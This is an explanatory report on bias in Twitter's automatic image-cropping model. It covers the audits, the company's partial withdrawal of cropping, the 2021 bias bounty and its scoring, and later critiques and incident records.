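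The difference is too large to be due to chance. With 3 cases in 100, the true rate for pictures like those in Twitter's sample could plausibly be as high as 9 per cent, while the range for the red-carpet photographs is 36 to 46 per cent. The choice of pictures can explain the gap. Prabhu and colleagues accepted only full-length photographs with logos behind the subject. Twitter's sample had no such requirement, and a crop of a tall head-and-shoulders picture can show little of the body.

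Many of the red-carpet photographs measured 2,000 by 3,000 pixels. The preview in this test kept the full width and 1,120 pixels of the height. Suppose the woman's head lies between 200 and 600 pixels from the top and the model scores a sponsor's logo 1,700 pixels down the highest. The preview then shows pixels 1,140 to 2,260, which contain her torso and legs but not her head. If the highest-scoring logo is instead beside her face, at 500 pixels, the preview runs from 0 to 1,120 and looks normal because it includes her head. Prabhu and colleagues found several crops that included the face by luck in this way, so the count of 138 understates how often the model missed the face.

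The rate for Twitter as a whole would depend on how many users posted full-length pictures with text or logos in them, so neither 3 nor 41 per cent can be taken as that rate. Both studies suggest that text, logos and accessories, rather than women's bodies, drew the crop. But the red-carpet albums included only women, so they cannot show whether men in front of the same logos would have had their heads cropped out as often. Yee and colleagues acknowledge that the cause makes little difference to someone looking at the preview, who sees only a woman's body without her head.

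The problem was also much rarer in the other two systems. Google's crop cut off part of the face in only three of the 336 photographs, and Apple's model never produced a male-gaze crop, even though, according to Apple's documentation, the model takes signs and posters into account. The team lists the Twitter model's focus on logos as an open question in *Future research directions*. It also proposes studying how compression affects bias, because compressed models often handle unfamiliar pictures badly. Twitter's check of its compressed network against standard gaze data could have missed a weakness that appeared mainly in photographs of people in front of a wall of logos.

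## How the crop was withdrawn and the incidents became case studies

### From promise to partial withdrawal

In a post on 1 October 2020, before it had found any bias in the crop, Twitter accepted that automatic cropping could do harm and promised to rely on the model less. The photo users saw while writing a tweet would be the photo that appeared in the timeline. Twitter expected some exceptions, such as very long or wide pictures, and said it would have to experiment with those.

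In March 2021 Twitter began testing a version of its iPhone and Android apps that showed photos of standard proportions in full. By 19 May, when it announced the audit's results, it had released the change to everyone on those apps and added an accurate preview to the window where people write tweets. Twitter now said that how to crop a picture was "a decision best made by people".

The release did not cover the website or pictures of unusual shape. Tony Arcieri's tall test images of Obama and McConnell were the kind of picture Twitter had listed as an exception. In September 2021 a Twitter spokeswoman told Tech Brew that retiring the algorithm was "a work in progress" and that the company was still working to bring uncropped photos to the website. Twitter also described the change as limited to the Home Timeline on mobile in its own post that month, whose opening Predictive Analytics World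 reprinted. Yet Hi-Network's *Twitter algorithmic bias bounty challenge unveils age, language and skin tone issues* cites a spokesperson who told ZDNet that Twitter had mostly eliminated the saliency algorithm. Both statements could be true if most people looked at pictures on their phones.

The change had gone further by May 2023, when the mathematician Paola Lopez said in the Weizenbaum Institute interview *Addressing the power struggles of combating algorithmic bias* that most pictures on Twitter stayed uncropped and that users placed the crop themselves when a picture needed one.

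### Why equal selection rates would not have been enough

Twitter could have tried to adjust the model until it chose each group equally often. Yee and colleagues argue in their audit that this would have left the main problem in place, which they call representational harm. This is harm done by how a person or group is shown or left out, including through stereotyping and under-representation. It is distinct from the loss of a job, a loan or another resource, but it can lead to such losses. In their example, a search for a name that people perceive as Black brings up advertisements about arrest records, which may make it harder for the person to get a job.

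Demographic parity measures how often a model chooses each group, regardless of what the pictures show. Yee and colleagues point out that the meaning of cropping one of two people out of a photo depends on whether the two are software engineers or criminals. Suppose users post 100 pictures that each show a Black person and a white person, 50 taken at award ceremonies and 50 at arrests. A model that chooses the white person in every ceremony picture and the Black person in every arrest picture has chosen each group 50 times, so it satisfies demographic parity even though its previews show Black people only as suspects.

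Cropping can also harm groups unequally even when it cuts them out equally often, because a group with few positive pictures loses more when a crop removes one of them.

Yee and colleagues also object to saliency cropping's assumption that every picture has a best, or at least acceptable, crop that eye-tracking data can predict. The person posting may care about something other than what catches a viewer's eye. For example, someone who posts a team photo to congratulate the colleague at its left edge wants that colleague in the preview, even if strangers would look elsewhere first.

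This argument would stand even if a larger study found none of the gaps that the audit did. But it doesn't measure the risk it describes. The audit includes no interviews with people the crop left out, and Yee and colleagues call for user studies before anyone settles on a replacement. They also accept that automatic cropping may suit services with smaller audiences and less sensitive content.

User control has a limit too, because the person who posts a picture is often not the only person in it. If Madland had chosen the crop himself, he would have decided whether his colleague appeared in the preview.

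### Three alternatives

Yee and colleagues list several alternatives to always cropping around the highest-scoring point. One is to choose the focal point at random, weighted by saliency score, which would reduce argmax bias. But each preview could still leave someone out, and a user who posted the same photo twice might get two different crops without knowing why. Users would also have no more control over the crop than before.

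Another option is to let users pick the focal point. One tap is enough, because the software can fit every preview shape around the same point. But this takes some effort for every picture, including the many for which the automatic crop would have been fine. When a crop can show only one of two people, the user rather than the software has to choose between them.

The third is to show the whole picture and fill any spare space with a plain background. This needs no model and crops nobody out, but it works badly for very tall or very wide pictures. The 600 by 3,000 picture in the earlier example would shrink to about 67 pixels wide in a 600 by 336 preview. Padding would fill 89 per cent of the preview, and both faces would be tiny.

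Twitter's release came closest to this last option. Yee and colleagues also suggest a mixture, in which the software proposes a crop but prompts the user to confirm it when the top-scoring points are far apart. Madland would have received that prompt for his screenshot if the two men's faces held the top scores, and most other users would not have had to confirm a crop.

### The bias bounty

The audit had covered only a few possible harms. Kyra Yee told Tech Brew that it reduced race to Black and white and that other things could be going wrong. Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team, proposed a bias bounty, a contest that pays outsiders for showing harms caused by an algorithm. She took the idea from security, where companies commonly pay hackers who report flaws. The model's code was already public, which eased worries inside Twitter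 about trade secrets.

In *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021), Twitter invited entries from 30 July to 6 August through HackerOne, a company that runs security bounties. Eight entries had arrived by the last evening and about 32 by the next morning, which left the team less than 48 hours to grade them. Four judges, including Twitter's head of security, chose the winners. Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021) lists prizes of $3,500, $1,000 and $500 for the top three entries, and $1,000 each for the most innovative and the most generalisable.

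A security flaw either lets an attacker in or does not, but people disagree about what counts as harm. Twitter therefore wrote a scoring system, and one entrant's paper shows how it worked. Verő, in *The Rich the Poor and the Attractive*, tested the crop on photographs of household objects and rooms from richer and poorer homes. The model tended to favour the poorer home's rooms and the richer home's objects, apparently because it was drawn to clutter, shine and logos. Verő then graded the entry herself. She gave it 20 points for stereotyping, 15 for erasure, 20 for under-representation and 8 for harm to reputation, or 63 in all. She multiplied this by the sum of five factors:

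63 × (1.2 + 1.3 + 1.3 + 1.0 + 1.5) = 396.9

The factors are the damage, the number of users affected, the likelihood of the harm, the strength of the evidence and the clarity of the write-up.

Sasha Costanza-Chock, research director at the Algorithmic Justice League, a US advocacy group, objected to the second factor. They told Tech Brew that the worst harms often fall on small groups, and that a score that rises with the number of people affected discourages research on, for example, trans people. If Verő's entry had concerned a small group and earned 1.0 instead of 1.3 for affected users, its score would have fallen by only about 5 per cent, to 378. That could still decide a close contest, and it might lead entrants to choose harms that affect larger groups. Costanza-Chock also praised parts of the system, including the extra points for work that covered more than one marginalised community.

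Entries about smaller groups could still win prizes under the scoring system. The Next Web's *Twitter’s image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021) reports that the team HALT AI won second prize for finding that the crop sometimes left out people with grey hair or dark skin and people using wheelchairs. Roya Pakzad came third for showing that it favoured Latin script over Arabic. She tested it with bilingual memes, according to 9to5Mac. Vincenzo di Cicco won the innovation prize with evidence that the model preferred emoji with lighter skin.

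### How the winning entry worked

Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student at the Swiss university EPFL, won first prize with a test that avoided some of the problems with the Obama and McConnell pictures, which showed two people in different clothes. He generated realistic artificial faces, altered them while leaving most of each face much the same, and compared each version's highest saliency score.

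HotHardware's *Twitter Image Crop Algorithm Shows Racial, Age And Body Type Biases* reports Kulynych's finding that lighter skin raised the score in 37 per cent of cases, a more stereotypically feminine appearance in 25 per cent, and a younger appearance in 18 per cent. Slimmer faces also tended to score higher. He concluded that the model favoured conventional standards of beauty and that its crops could leave out people who did not meet them.

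These percentages describe which changes accompanied a higher score. The 37 per cent figure does not mean that the crop chose the lighter of two faces 37 per cent of the time, which would be a preference for darker skin. To judge the size of the percentages, a reader would also need to know how often darker skin or an older appearance raised the score. Several features often changed together, so the test did not isolate skin tone, and a person had to judge whether a face had become more feminine. A higher score for a single portrait also doesn't guarantee that the crop would choose that face in a shared picture, since Yee and colleagues found that joining two portraits changed the model's racial preferences.

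Kulynych told The Next Web that the contest had left too little time for rigour and that his entry had plenty of limitations. He thought the speed was worthwhile because early hints of harm could prompt a company to act years before anyone had proof. But he also warned that many harms come from what a company designs an algorithm to do rather than from bugs, as when a system spreads clickbait because its owner wants more clicks.

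Kenway, François, Costanza-Chock and colleagues point out in *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms*, a study for the Algorithmic Justice League, that a company needs staff and procedures to act on the reports a bounty produces. They also found that companies running security bounties can usually keep the findings secret. According to AIhub's *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms* (2022), the study recommends some guarantee of public disclosure. Twitter was more open than is usual for security bounties, since it linked to the winners' code.

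### Users as auditors

Shen and colleagues use the Twitter case as an example of what they call everyday algorithm auditing, in which users find and test harmful system behaviour during ordinary use. The process can have four stages, and Madland's thread went through all of them: someone notices a problem, spreads the word, tests explanations with other people and, if the audit succeeds, gets the system changed.

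They say formal tests miss problems because testers can look only for the ones they have thought of. They cite a team that spent months removing gender and racial bias from an image-captioning system, then learned after release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as churches. The same explanation fits the crops that left out women's heads and the problem with Arabic script. Twitter's test before release could not have found either problem because it used pairs of faces.

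Shen and colleagues say that Twitter missed the racial bias because people used the crop in ways the team had not foreseen. That explanation fits the main complaint less well, because Twitter had tested for racial bias but used too few pictures. Users made up for this mostly by drawing attention to the possible bias, and the later audits were needed to measure it.

Public attention to bias in the crop was also uneven. In January 2019 a Twitter user noticed that the preview of a VentureBeat article had cropped out the heads of two women and kept those of two men. Few people joined in, and Twitter changed nothing. Twenty months later, thousands of people tested the same algorithm. Shen and colleagues suggest that the Black Lives Matter movement had made people more alert to racial bias, and that the 2020 tests were easier to copy and vary. They leave the question open, partly because another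 thread about gender got much more attention that November.

Their other cases suggest that publicity depends more on whether users can talk to one another than on the strength of their evidence. Guests on the hotel site Booking.com found that even the lowest marks produced a rating of 2.5 out of 10, but they could not discuss it on the site, and the discovery got little publicity. Business owners on the review site Yelp suspected that it hid good reviews of firms that refused to buy advertising. They organised on Yelp's forums and attracted wide coverage and many lawsuits, although they never proved their case.

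This may help explain why Zoom faced less pressure. Its users could complain on Twitter, but they could not easily repeat Madland's comparison there or build on one another's results.

### Who gained from the response

Lopez is more interested in what happened after Twitter listened to its users. She draws on the philosopher Michel Foucault, who studied how knowledge and power support each other. In her account, Twitter first exercised power through a model that determined what everyone saw, and users resisted by accusing it of bias. Twitter then turned the accusation into its own project. It measured the bias, removed the tool and held a contest to find other biases, which stabilised its position.

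In her interview with the Weizenbaum Institute, Lopez explains that the accusation of bias worked because engineers accept numbers, and a bias test produces them. Talk of bias therefore leads to specific changes more readily than talk of ethics does. But the same precision narrows the debate to one tool and leaves out wider inequalities of money and power.

She also criticises the prize money. Twitter paid $7,000 in total to five winning entries, leaving more than four in five of the roughly 32 entries unpaid. Users had long done such work without pay, and Chowdhury had presented the bounty as a remedy for that.

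Other facts support Lopez's reading. Twitter chose the algorithm, the rules and the judges, and it had already withdrawn most of the crop on mobile, so new faults in it posed little risk to the company. But the contest also brought bad publicity, including an NBC report headlined *Twitter's racist algorithm is also ageist, ableist and Islamaphobic, researchers find*. Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* credits the company for volunteering evidence against itself, both in the contest and in a study that found its timeline amplified right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones in six of seven countries.

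Lopez says the ethics team did its best within the company's limits. The problem with her account is that almost any response could count as stabilising. Denying the bias and keeping the crop would also have protected Twitter's position. Her account is more useful for explaining why the reforms were fragile. No US law obliged Twitter to open its algorithm to outsiders, and the contest went ahead because executives agreed to it. Chowdhury hoped to make the contest permanent, though Twitter had announced it as a one-off. Lopez said that by May 2023 the company had broken up the ethics team and, under Elon Musk, no longer seemed concerned about bias.

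The bounty format remained in use after the team ended. OECD OPSI, which collects examples of innovation in public services, describes a later project called Bias Buccaneers, whose first bounty involved companies including Microsoft and Twitter.

### The incident record

The Twitter case is also listed as *Incident 103* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. The entry dates the case to 18 September 2020 and links to four reports, which cover the users' complaints, Twitter's audit and the bounty. Its notes on who benefited combine the results of the audit and the bounty: people with lighter skin, younger people, women and people without disabilities.

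The summary credits "researchers" with revealing the bias and does not mention the users who are central to Shen and colleagues' account. It also lists "non-male users" among those harmed, although it says the crop favoured women's faces. The male-gaze crops could justify listing them, but the summary omits those crops.

The entry names Twitter as the only company responsible and does not mention Zoom. Shen and colleagues likewise list the episode under Twitter's crop and mention the virtual background only to explain how Madland came to post the picture.
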